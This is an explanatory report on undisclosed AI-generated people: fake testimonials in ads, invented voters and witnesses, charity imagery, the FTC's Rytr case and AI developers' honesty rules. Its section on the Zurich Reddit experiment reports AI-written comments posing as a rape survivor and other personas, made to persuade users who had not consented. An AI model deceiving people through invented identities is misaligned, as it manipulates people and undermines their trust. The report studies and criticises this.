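Labelling was worse on real posts. The researchers examined 500 of them by hand, using the European Commission's broad definition of a deepfake, which includes plausible people who don't exist. Among the posts they found by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "celebrity", 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

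Paid adverts have separate rules from the posts in that audit. Meta is gradually introducing an "AI info" label for adverts with generated images, including some made with other companies' tools. TechWyse's *Google and Meta Turn AI Ad Disclosure Into Campaign Data* explains that the label is normally on the "About this ad" screen, behind a three-dot menu, and only sometimes beside the word "Sponsored". In June 2026, Jon Loomer Digital's *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More* reported a new AI disclosure checkbox in Meta's advertising software. Google lets advertisers label their own adverts, and its *AI Transparency in ads* says provenance information appears in My Ads Center after a click.

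A shopper scrolling past an advert doesn't see labels hidden behind a menu, so an advertiser would be unwise to rely on them for the "conspicuous" disclosure New York requires. Browser Media's *AI disclosure in ads* says YouTube has no blanket disclosure rule for ordinary commercial adverts. It complains of repeated unlabelled adverts there in which two AI-generated women say how much weight they lost with a Pilates app.

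The IAB wants visible labels only where AI could materially mislead consumers. It also wants every advert to carry C2PA metadata so that platforms can add labels, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*. This division of labour is sensible if platforms keep and read the metadata, but the September test suggests that they do so unreliably.

### 3,379 flagged adverts

In October 2026, Resemble AI published a study of Facebook and Instagram adverts that it had found by searching for 509 brands. The company scanned 37,768 images and videos with software it sells for detecting synthetic media. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the software flagged 3,379 of them, about one in eleven, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of those had any mention of AI in the advert's text. Resemble classed 70% of the fakes it labelled as photorealistic,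 and 46% showed a person.

The total depends heavily on the detector's error rate. Suppose it misses no fakes but wrongly flags 2% of genuine files. The 34,389 files it cleared would then be 98% of the genuine ones, so it would have wrongly flagged about 700, roughly one in five of all flagged files. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine files, there would be about 1,800 mistakes, more than half of all flagged files. Any fakes it missed would raise the true total, and Resemble calls its rates a floor, partly because the main scan ignored sound.

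The finding about disclosure is more reliable. Even with 700 mistakes, only two of the remaining 2,680 or so files would have come with a mention of AI. But a search of the advert's text wouldn't find a notice inside the picture or a label in Meta's menu. Resemble also couldn't establish where most of the adverts had run, so how many broke the law in New York or the EU is unknown. None of the 971 files it checked for provenance metadata had any. The advertisers may never have included it, or Meta may have removed it.

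### Does a label cure a fake testimonial?

A prominent "AI-generated" label on the advert with the unnamed woman usually corrects the only mistake viewers make, which is to think that a model posed. With the same label on the "Maria, 42" advert, viewers can still believe that a real customer recovered. Judging by the experiments on false news posts, some readers would grow suspicious of the whole advert, but the effects in those experiments were small. None of the experiments tested an invented customer's account of a product, so they support Loeb & Loeb's doubts about such notices only indirectly.

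A notice that no customer had this experience could correct the false belief, but an advertiser who printed it beside the eczema story would have little reason to keep the story. A label is useful for identifying an illustration, but an advertiser with a fake testimonial needs a real customer or a different script.

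## What changes when the invented person is a voter, a witness or someone in need?

An invented customer misleads shoppers about a product, while an invented voter, witness or victim misleads people about what the public wants, what happened, or who needs help. In the United States, the law on fake testimonials mostly doesn't apply to people who publish messages from invented voters, witnesses or victims, and many election deepfake laws protect only real candidates. Courts also protect false political speech far more strongly than false advertising. Charities sometimes have a good reason to use a generated face, to hide a real victim's identity, but they still need to tell donors that the face is generated.

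### What the audience infers

Suppose a political campaign takes the picture of the woman, removes the jar of cream, and adds the caption "Maria, 42, nurse. I always voted the other way, but not this time." Readers will conclude that at least one nurse has changed sides. A cream company could replace Maria's eczema story with real test results, but the campaign has no such substitute, because its message is that people like Maria exist.

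The number of invented people also matters more in politics. Unlike fifty invented customers repeating one claim about a cream, fifty invented voters make a candidate look popular, which may win over people who have never thought about the candidate's policies.

An invented witness makes people believe an event happened. If Maria says she saw the police fire first, viewers may form an opinion about a real shooting and real officers. The case of someone in need is different because the need can be real even when the person isn't. A charity that shows an invented hungry woman may be raising money in a district where thousands of women are hungry.

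These mistakes are also hard to discover. Someone who buys a useless cream may notice that it doesn't work, but donors rarely see how a charity spends their money, and voters can't easily check whether a stranger on TikTok really supports a candidate.

The FTC's rule on fake reviews covers businesses and what they sell, so it doesn't apply to a campaign asking for votes. New York's disclosure law for synthetic performers also concerns adverts for goods and services. The FTC generally has no power over genuine non-profit organisations, so regulating charities falls mainly to state attorneys general. They can act against fundraisers who deliberately deceive donors, since the Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) that the First Amendment does not protect such deception. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority regulates charity adverts but not those whose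 main purpose is to influence voters.

### Invented voters in American campaigns

Campaigns can use invented voters without deceiving anyone. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of simulated voters, on whom a campaign can test its messages. As with a layout mock-up, the staff know that the people are invented. The campaign would mislead the public only if it published the simulated opinions as those of real people.

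Fake accounts have posed as voters for years. Fortune (2024) describes how Spamouflage, a pro-China network, created many accounts that mimicked American users, though they mostly recycled other people's posts. Image and video models now let operators give such accounts a face and a voice.

The best-documented case from the 2026 midterms comes from a *New York Times* investigation by Tiffany Hsu, reprinted in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). The *Times* found at least 304 TikTok accounts that posted videos of invented Trump supporters. In three of the videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all say, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." Other characters include a woman in a wheelchair and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat. The accounts the *Times* reviewed did not identify these people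 as AI-generated, and researchers said the comments suggested that many viewers thought they were real.

Nobody has established who made the accounts. Most were purportedly based in American states, but their English was stilted. TikTok reviewed all 304 and said it found no sign of a covert influence operation, only spammers looking for engagement. The Republican National Committee said it wasn't involved. According to Hsu, neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network.

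Money is a plausible motive. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), an AFP report, mentions a pro-Trump character whose Instagram profile led to a shop selling political artwork for up to $500. Another, a woman soldier pictured with Trump, gained nearly a million followers before Instagram suspended the account. Such accounts mislead viewers about public support whether the operator wants votes or advertising income. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told the *Times* that the videos give "an illusion of a consensus". That is a reasonable description, but neither report measures whether the videos changed any votes.

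Official campaigns have used invented people too. During a New York mayoral debate in October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted an advert in which AI-generated "supporters" of Zohran Mamdani, including pimps, drug dealers and drunk drivers, explained why they backed him. TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery* reports that the campaign deleted the advert and called it an unapproved draft. Washington Square News (2025), a student newspaper, reports that the watchdog group Common Cause New York thought the undisclosed use of AI might break state election law. Few viewers can have believed that the supporters were real. Critics mainly objected that the advert was racist and Islamophobic, and labelling it as AI-generated would not have addressed that objection.

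The invented people can also be a crowd. SBS Star's *AI-Generated Political Ads Spark Controversy Over Mockery and Misinformation* says that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas, used AI to enlarge the crowd in an advert. Viewers can take such a crowd as evidence of how many people came, even though no one in it says anything.

It is hard to tell how common any of this is, because the available counts combine invented people with deepfakes of candidates and other AI imagery. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified 164 political adverts made or enhanced with AI, 69% of which had no AI disclaimer. The share without a disclaimer is probably higher, since the project found some of the adverts by searching for disclaimers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million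 on AI-made ads*, reports a later spending estimate and a similar share without a disclaimer, more than 70%.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) looked at what candidates post themselves. In a random sample of 505 posts on X with images that an AI model had classed as generated, none carried a disclosure from the candidate or from X. But the same model wrongly flagged about one in ten genuine images in the validation test, and it flagged only 6% of all images on the campaigns' X accounts, so many of the 505 posts may contain ordinary photographs that needed no label.

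Campaigns have a reason to leave AI labels off their ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the political consultants' trade association in which voters trusted videos less when they carried an AI disclaimer, and some of those videos were real.

### Election laws written for candidates

Legislators mostly had fakes of real candidates in mind. Penelope Tsernoglou, who co-sponsored Michigan's law, told Michigan Public (2026) that one of her concerns was that voters would think a candidate had said or done something they hadn't. A candidate who is faked has an obvious grievance and can deny the fake in public, but an invented nurse who changes sides doesn't attribute any words to a candidate.

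Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 states that passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025. Most of these laws apply only for 30 to 120 days before an election, depending on the law, and nearly all of those that require disclosure target "materially deceptive" content. Whether such a law covers Maria depends on how it defines deception.

| Law | What it covers | Does it cover Maria the nurse? |
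|---|---|---|
| Texas | Deceptive video that appears to show a "real person" doing something they didn't do | No |
| California's AB 2839 | Deceptive media about candidates, officials, or voting equipment and sites | No |
| Singapore | Realistic false representations of candidates in online election advertising | No |
| New York | Realistic AI media showing a scene that never happened, except satire | Probably |
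| Wisconsin | AI-generated audio or video in campaign communications | Probably |
| India | All "synthetically generated information" on online platforms | Yes |
| EU (AI Act) | Deepfakes, which the Commission takes to include plausible invented people | Yes, on the Commission's reading |

The broader laws don't depend on who is in the picture. India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require platforms to label synthetic content prominently and embed permanent provenance markers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In New York, campaigns can avoid labelling an advert by arguing that it is satire. Governor Hochul has proposed banning AI depictions of candidates in political adverts within 90 days of an election, 404 Media reports. The ban would be stricter than the present law for candidates, but it wouldn't cover Maria.

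Even a law that covers invented voters works only if someone can find the person responsible. New York could hold Cuomo's campaign to a labelling rule, but it would struggle to enforce one against the unknown operators of 304 TikTok accounts. The platforms can act more easily because they can remove linked accounts for spam or deception without deciding whether any one video is illegal.

### Why American courts protect false political speech

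An advertiser who lies about a product has almost no constitutional defence, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it is not misleading. False political speech gets much more protection. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court made it very hard for officials to win damages for criticism of their public conduct. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lose all protection merely because they are false. Federal appeals courts have since struck down Minnesota and Ohio bans on false campaign statements.

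Judges give two main reasons. A government that can punish political lies can also punish its critics by calling them liars. And in a campaign, opponents and journalists have the motive and the opportunity to answer a false claim, which is seldom the case when the claim is about a skin cream.

Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, sued over California's election deepfake laws on the day the governor signed them in September 2024. X, Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee brought their own challenges. One of the laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. On 20 August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble because a federal statute limits platforms' liability for what users post. The court did not decide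 the free-speech claims.

The court did decide them nine days later in the case on AB 2839, which restricted the people who distribute deceptive election media. California had defended its laws by arguing that the deepfakes they covered were unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Judge Mendez held that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. MLex's *California law prohibiting deceptive election communications enjoined by US judge* (2025) quotes him calling the law "well intentioned but constitutionally infirm". The injunction protects only the people and companies that sued, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers.

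These rulings don't settle whether a state could require a short notice saying that the voter in an advert is generated. Such a rule would be much narrower than AB 2839, because it wouldn't ban anything or require officials to judge whether the message was true. But it would still make political speakers say something they would rather not, and courts are more suspicious of that in politics than in commercial advertising. The size of the notice could also matter, since Mendez objected in his preliminary ruling in October 2024 that the label AB 2839 required on parodies could fill the whole screen.

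The usual argument that lies should be answered with more speech is weaker for invented voters. A candidate shown in a deepfake can say "I never said that", but an opponent who says that a voter, such as a nurse called Maria, doesn't exist has to prove it and risks insulting a real nurse. The legal scholar Nate Persily, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), thinks the bigger danger is that people will dismiss real material as fake. Invented witnesses would make that easier, since anyone accused by a real witness could point to the invented ones.

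### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested invented people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posed as ordinary members and posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

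Some accounts had detailed personal histories. One posed as a male survivor of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers described their design in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

- a generic reply, for which the language model saw only the post;
- a personalised reply, for which another model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts;
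- a reply from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The generic replies earned deltas about 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the third kind 9%. Comments by human users earned them about 3% of the time.

Random assignment supports a comparison among the three versions, and personalisation added almost nothing. The comparison with human users is much weaker, because people choose which posts to answer and many leave only a quick remark, whereas the AI wrote a full argument every time. The results also don't show how much the invented histories helped, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which comments included them. A reader who gave the supposed rape survivor a delta may have been persuaded by the commenter's reasoning or by the belief that he was a survivor.

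The moderators objected that the forum's members had never agreed to take part, that its rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that users had been profiled. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The prompts given to the AI model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers said that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI, and that a human had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. They argued that society needs to know what malicious operators could already do in secret. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not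 to publish.

Their argument gives a reason to hide that an AI wrote the comments, but not to invent a rape, since the model could have made its case without a personal history. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on past discussions from the same forum without deceiving its members. That method can't show how people behave in a live argument, so the Zurich team had something to gain from a field test, though not from inventing trauma.

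### Generated pictures of poverty and abuse

Aid agencies have argued for decades about "poverty porn", meaning pictures that use people's suffering to raise money. Critics say these pictures exploit the people photographed, who may be children or may not feel free to refuse, and teach donors to see whole countries as helpless. A generated picture avoids the first problem because nobody posed for it, but it may make the second worse.

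For *Reflections before the storm* (2023), Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens tried to reverse the stereotype by asking the image generator Midjourney for Black African doctors treating poor, sick white children. In more than 300 attempts, it almost always made the patients Black. Image models learn from existing pictures, so a charity that types a neutral request may still get the stereotype. The charity can also choose how much misery to show, whereas a photographer has to work with the people who are there.

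*The Guardian* reported in October 2025 that Alenichev had collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty that individuals and charities had used in social media campaigns. The children's charity Plan International used AI-generated images of girls in a 2023 campaign against child marriage, and said this protected "the privacy and dignity of real girls". It has since advised its staff not to depict individual children with AI. The United Nations posted a video with AI-generated re-enactments of sexual violence in war, including the testimony of a woman from Burundi. It removed the video after the newspaper asked about it, and said that mixing real footage with near-real AI-generated content could threaten the integrity of information.

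Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, found that people were less willing to donate when they knew that the child in an appeal was AI-generated. The effect was weaker if the charity gave an ethical reason for using the image. These experiments mostly measured what people said they would give, so the effect on real donations could differ. Still, they suggest that charities may raise less money if they disclose that an image is AI-generated, which gives them the same temptation to say nothing that advertisers and campaigns face.

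### A true story with a generated face

The strongest case for a generated face is a survivor who wants to speak but would be in danger if anyone recognised her. Her words are true, and she has agreed to their use. A black box over her eyes protects her less than people assume and can make her look like a suspect. A generated face lets viewers see an expression and may lead them to listen to her as they would to anyone else.

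The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) shows that a film can disguise witnesses with other faces and still be open with viewers about it. Its director, David France, filmed gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution and used AI to cover their faces with those of volunteers. France tells viewers about the disguises at the start, and a slight softness around the faces reminds them later. A generated face could protect a survivor in the same way without exposing a volunteer to any risk.

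The picture misleads viewers only about what the speaker looks like, as with the clinic that puts a generated face beside a real patient's words. The charity can correct that with one sentence beside the picture, such as "Her words are real, but we have changed her face to protect her." Viewers then know that the testimony is real, which they could not learn from a bare "AI-generated" label.

The objection about stereotypes still applies, because somebody has to choose the new face. If the charity picks a younger, thinner or more tearful woman than the one who spoke, it has added to her story without her involvement. She should approve the face as well as the words. If the charity has combined several women's accounts into one, no single woman gave that account, so the sentence about changing her face would be false.

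Donor trust is harder to protect, because outsiders can't check a witness whose identity the charity is hiding. They couldn't check an anonymous quotation either, but a realistic face can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In 2023, Amnesty International illustrated the police response to protests in Colombia with generated pictures, including one of officers dragging a woman away. Amnesty had labelled them and said it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals, but it withdrew them after critics warned that they could discredit its real evidence. The pictures showed events as well as faces, and a viewer could reasonably take a photograph of an arrest as proof that it happened. A charity that only needs to hide someone's identity can often use a silhouette, a photograph taken from behind, or a drawing, which is unlikely to be mistaken for proof.

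## Is the company that supplies the tool responsible?

In the United States, a company that supplies a general AI tool is probably not liable when a customer uses it to invent a reviewer, unless the company knew or had reason to know what the customer was doing. A company that writes the false story itself and sells the finished advert has a much weaker defence. The main American case concerns Rytr, a small AI writing service. It never reached a court, and the FTC has now argued both for and against holding Rytr responsible.

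### What Rytr sold

Rytr's subscribers could generate 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blogs and story plots. The FTC's *Complaint* is about one of them, "Testimonial & Review", which Rytr had offered since April 2021. A subscriber picked a language and a tone, typed a few keywords, and received up to three versions to copy. Unlimited text cost $29 a month.

The tool filled in whatever the subscriber left out, inventing the reviewer as well as the opinion. One person typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another asked about a roof inspection and got a review by "a roofer by trade" who had used the company for more than two years, though the user had mentioned neither the trade nor the two years.

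According to the FTC, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 of these reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about one every 68 seconds. Even if two-thirds of those were alternative versions, no shopper could have had enough experiences to account for the rest.

### The case against Rytr

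The FTC announced the case in September 2024, after a three-to-two vote and with a settlement already agreed. The agency relied on two legal theories under section 5 of the FTC Act.

The first was that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This theory makes a supplier liable for giving others the means to mislead consumers. It goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The retailers knew the truth, so the manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, because the labels misled shoppers.

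The FTC's second theory was unfairness, which doesn't require the company to have lied to anyone. A business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC argued that shoppers couldn't tell Rytr's reviews from real ones, that honest competitors would lose sales, and that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

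Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 required no payment but banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. Read literally, this wording would have let Rytr keep a general writing tool that could produce a review if a user asked for one.

Consumer groups wanted action of this kind. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that facilitate the abuse, face too few consequences. Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, had made markets less efficient. Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises businesses, called the case an "Aggressive New Position on Unfairness and Means and Instrumentalities Liability" in the title of its commentary.

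### The dissents

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) disputed the first theory, arguing that the FTC had traditionally used it against two kinds of supplier. Some sold things that were deceptive in themselves or had no purpose except deception, such as mislabelled art or the punch boards that shops used for illegal lotteries. Others wrote misleading sales material for others to repeat, like the people at the top of a pyramid scheme.

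In his view, Rytr's tool was neither, because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. He argued that when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, the supplier should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break the law. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because people could use it without infringing copyright. He wrote that under the majority's theory, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because somebody might use it to write a fake review.

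Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on unfairness. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any posted Rytr review. She also saw a benefit in the invented details, since someone who reads the draft about dog shampoo might remember that their own dog has been shedding more and correct the review to say so.

The dissenters were right that a case about fake reviews should include at least one that a shopper could have read, since the tool had been available for more than three years. But their description of a customer polishing a draft doesn't explain the subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews of moving services. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts would probably have been fake if anyone had used them.

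The comparison with Word is also weaker than it looks, because Word doesn't invent the dog and Microsoft doesn't sell a version labelled "Testimonial & Review". Honest users need help with wording, which they can get from a tool that doesn't make up their experience. Such a tool could ask Holyoak's shampoo customer, "Did you notice any change in shedding?" and write only what the customer answered.

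### The reversal

By December 2025 Ferguson chaired the FTC, and its only other member was Mark Meador, also a Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December, with Rytr's consent, the two commissioners cancelled the order.

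The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. It recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception:

- it supplies deceptive marketing material that a seller then uses on consumers;
- it supplies something inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law.

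The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr fit none of them. The usage records came closest to showing knowledge, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew what happened to the reviews or that anyone had published them.

One step in their reasoning is poor. They wrote that the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft of a review". But in the cited paragraph, the original commissioners accused the service of generating "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and they didn't mention editing.

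The FTC said it would still pursue people who use AI to break the law, and on the same day it sent the warning letters described earlier. Its current policy is therefore to pursue businesses that use fake reviews and mostly leave toolmakers alone.

### Does a tool "create" a review?

The FTC's case against Rytr didn't rely on the reviews rule, which was not yet in force in September 2024. The rule forbids businesses to "write, create, or sell" fake reviews, and this ban has no knowledge requirement. If Rytr's software counts as writing the review, the company could be liable under the rule without knowing anything about its subscribers.

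Some of what the FTC wrote when it adopted the rule supports that reading. *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that brokers of fake reviews are generally "selling" them, because customers pay the brokers to provide them. FTC staff guidance adds that advertising agencies can be liable for what they write or create. A subscriber who pays $29 and receives a thousand finished reviews has bought something similar.

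But the rule defines a consumer review as one that has appeared on a website or platform, so Rytr's output was not yet a review when Rytr delivered it. A trade association asked the FTC to drop that condition, and the agency refused because an unpublished review deceives nobody. The FTC mentioned AI tools mainly in a footnote aimed at the people who use them. It warned that the tools help "bad actors" produce realistic fakes cheaply and said it hoped the rule would deter such use.

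Ferguson's dissent gives another reason for doubt. Earlier in 2024, the FTC had dropped a "means and instrumentalities" provision from its rule on impersonating businesses and government, after commenters warned that it would make unwitting suppliers liable. The agency is unlikely to have imposed the same liability on AI companies a few months later through the word "create" in its reviews rule. That liability would have been heavy, because a business that breaks the reviews rule must compensate injured consumers even if it lacked the knowledge needed for civil penalties.

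The rule's definition of a testimonial is different because it doesn't say that the advertising message must already have appeared. A finished video of "Maria, 42" describing her eczema fits that definition more easily than a draft review does.

### Three products

The cream-maker could get its invented customer from a general image model, a general chatbot, or a service that sells videos of generated "customers" for adverts. The legal theories lead to different answers for each.

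| Theory | Image model | Chatbot asked for fifty customer reviews | "Customer" video service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently deceptive product | No | No | Only if it sells little except invented customers |
| Supplies deceptive material | No, the picture makes no claim | Arguable, since it writes the false stories | Yes, if it writes the script |
| Knows or has reason to know | Rarely | Depends on what the company monitors | Often, if it handles the script and the product photo |
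| Unfairness | Very hard to show | Hard to show | Easier, if the lawful uses are few |
| "Creates" or "sells" under the reviews rule | Usually no testimonial yet | Doubtful before publication | Likely, if it writes the story |

Responsibility is easy to judge for an image model, because its developer usually can't tell from the request how the picture will be used. Holding the developer liable for a caption that presents the invented person as real would be close to blaming a camera maker for a false caption on a photograph.

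The chatbot is a harder case because the user's request can indicate what the reviews are for. A person who asks for one review may be a customer who wants help with the wording, as Ferguson supposed. A person who asks for fifty different people praising the cream can't be asking for that kind of help, because nobody has fifty customers' experiences. The request could still be lawful, since the user might be filling a mock-up or testing software that detects fake reviews. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" something just because its model processed the words. A court would probably want evidence that staff, or a monitoring system they relied on, had noticed the request.

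Companies supply the third product under several business models. HeyGen's avatars can hold an advertiser's product, and TikTok offers advertisers stock avatars called Symphony. FTC staff say the rule does not ban all use of such avatars in marketing, and that an avatar's testimonial breaks it only if the underlying testimonial is "fake or false". A company that supplies only the avatar and leaves the script to the advertiser can therefore point to honest uses, such as reading out a real customer's words.

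The service mostly loses that defence if it also writes "my eczema cleared in three weeks" and delivers the finished advert. It has then done an advertising agency's job and can be liable as an agency would be. Terms that make the advertiser promise to obey the law may help the service recover money from the advertiser, but they don't bind the FTC.

### What could move responsibility to the toolmaker

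A feature designed to present invented people as real is some evidence that the supplier expects the tool to be used that way. A button marked "customer testimonial" doesn't prove bad intent, because businesses also edit testimonials from real customers. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation if the button generates the customer's name, age and medical history.

A company's marketing can be stronger evidence of its responsibility than the design of its tool. Ferguson cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that companies could be liable for distributing file-sharing software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement, even though the software had lawful uses. By analogy, a service that advertised "hundreds of happy customers without the customers" would struggle to claim it was a neutral tool.

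Under the FTC's present approach, what matters most is whether the supplier knew of actual misuse. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company that used it to mislead buyers. The clockmaker was liable because it knew about this and did nothing. An AI company would be in a similar position if it kept serving an account after defrauded shoppers complained about it or a regulator's letter named it.

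A rule that depends on knowledge can reward a company for not looking. A "reason to know" standard reduces that problem because it also covers a company that ignores obvious signs. Ferguson uses this standard in most of his dissent, but near the end he writes that the government must show the defendant "knew". The difference could decide a case like Rytr's, where the company had the records and nobody alleged that its staff had read them.

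The availability of safeguards mattered little in the Rytr case but more in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). A federal appeals court held Neovi liable for unfair practices because its website created and sent cheques for users without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. The software had lawful uses, but Neovi had ample evidence of fraud and had failed to take adequate precautions. A review tool could take cheap precautions that wouldn't hinder honest customers, such as limiting how many reviews one account generates for one business or refusing to add experiences the user hasn't described.

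The best argument against going further is that suppliers can't verify what their users tell them. If a chatbot company were liable for every false review, it might refuse to help with any reviews, which would most hurt the customers who find writing hardest. Ferguson also warns that such liability could strangle a new technology "in its cradle". This is persuasive for general tools, but less so for a service that mainly sells invented customers, because much of the lost innovation would be a cheaper way to deceive people.

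Britain already holds some suppliers responsible under a 2024 Act that bans services that help traders produce fake reviews. The EU requires providers to mark output as AI-generated, but that duty doesn't make them responsible for a customer's false story.

### What remains untested

Neither the Rytr settlement nor its cancellation is a court ruling, so a future FTC could revive the original theory, and no judge has tested the current one. The agency also left open whether it can pursue companies for "assisting and facilitating" someone else's deception. When a business group asked it to confirm that the FTC Act gives it no express power to do so, it declined to address the point.

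An AI company might also claim immunity under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create or develop, so a company's claim to immunity should be weaker the more its tool invents. Rytr could have argued that its subscribers chose the product and the tone, and decided what to post. The FTC could have answered that Rytr's tool had invented the roofer and his two years as a customer.

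Existing cases suggest the same answer but don't settle the question. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a company that ran a network of online marketers, some of whom used fake news sites with made-up consumer comments to sell diet products. LeadClick knew about the sites and took part by requesting edits to them. An AI company usually has no such contact with its customers' adverts, but its software may have written the entire text.

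Ferguson argued that a writing tool is an input to speech, and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict it. The amendment doesn't protect misleading adverts, but a ban on the tool would also stop people from using it to write honest reviews. A court would be more likely to uphold an order against inventing customers' experiences than one that prohibited the whole service, as the order against Rytr did.

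## What do AI developers' rules say, and do their models follow them?

OpenAI and Anthropic both require their models to be honest, but those rules mainly cover a model's own statements. Whether a model may write a fake review for someone else to publish depends on the developer's rules about harm and its usage policies, which ban deception in general and only sometimes mention fake reviews. Tests show that models don't always follow their developers' rules, but there is little evidence from these tests about how often a model will invent a customer.

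Developers publish two kinds of rules. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and the developer enforces it by restricting or closing accounts. When the cream-maker asks for a testimonial from Maria, the specification should shape the model's answer. The usage policy still applies later, when the cream-maker runs the testimonial in an advert and the model is no longer involved.

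### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address.

Suppose the cream-maker asks GPT for a testimonial in which Maria's eczema clears in three weeks, and says the text is for a product page.

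OpenAI's honesty value doesn't clearly cover this case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". GPT wouldn't be telling the cream-maker anything false, because the cream-maker knows that Maria doesn't exist. Shoppers would be misled, but they never talk to GPT.

Minimising harm fits the request better, since it includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, such as someone with eczema buying the cream because of Maria. Care also gives GPT a reason to decline, because in Newsroom America's summary it covers the circumstances of those affected and relevant professional norms, which for a decent copywriter include not inventing patients.

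The other two values are less helpful. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which applies both to the cream-maker choosing its own advertising and to the shopper who wants true information when choosing a cream. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, favours writing the testimonial.

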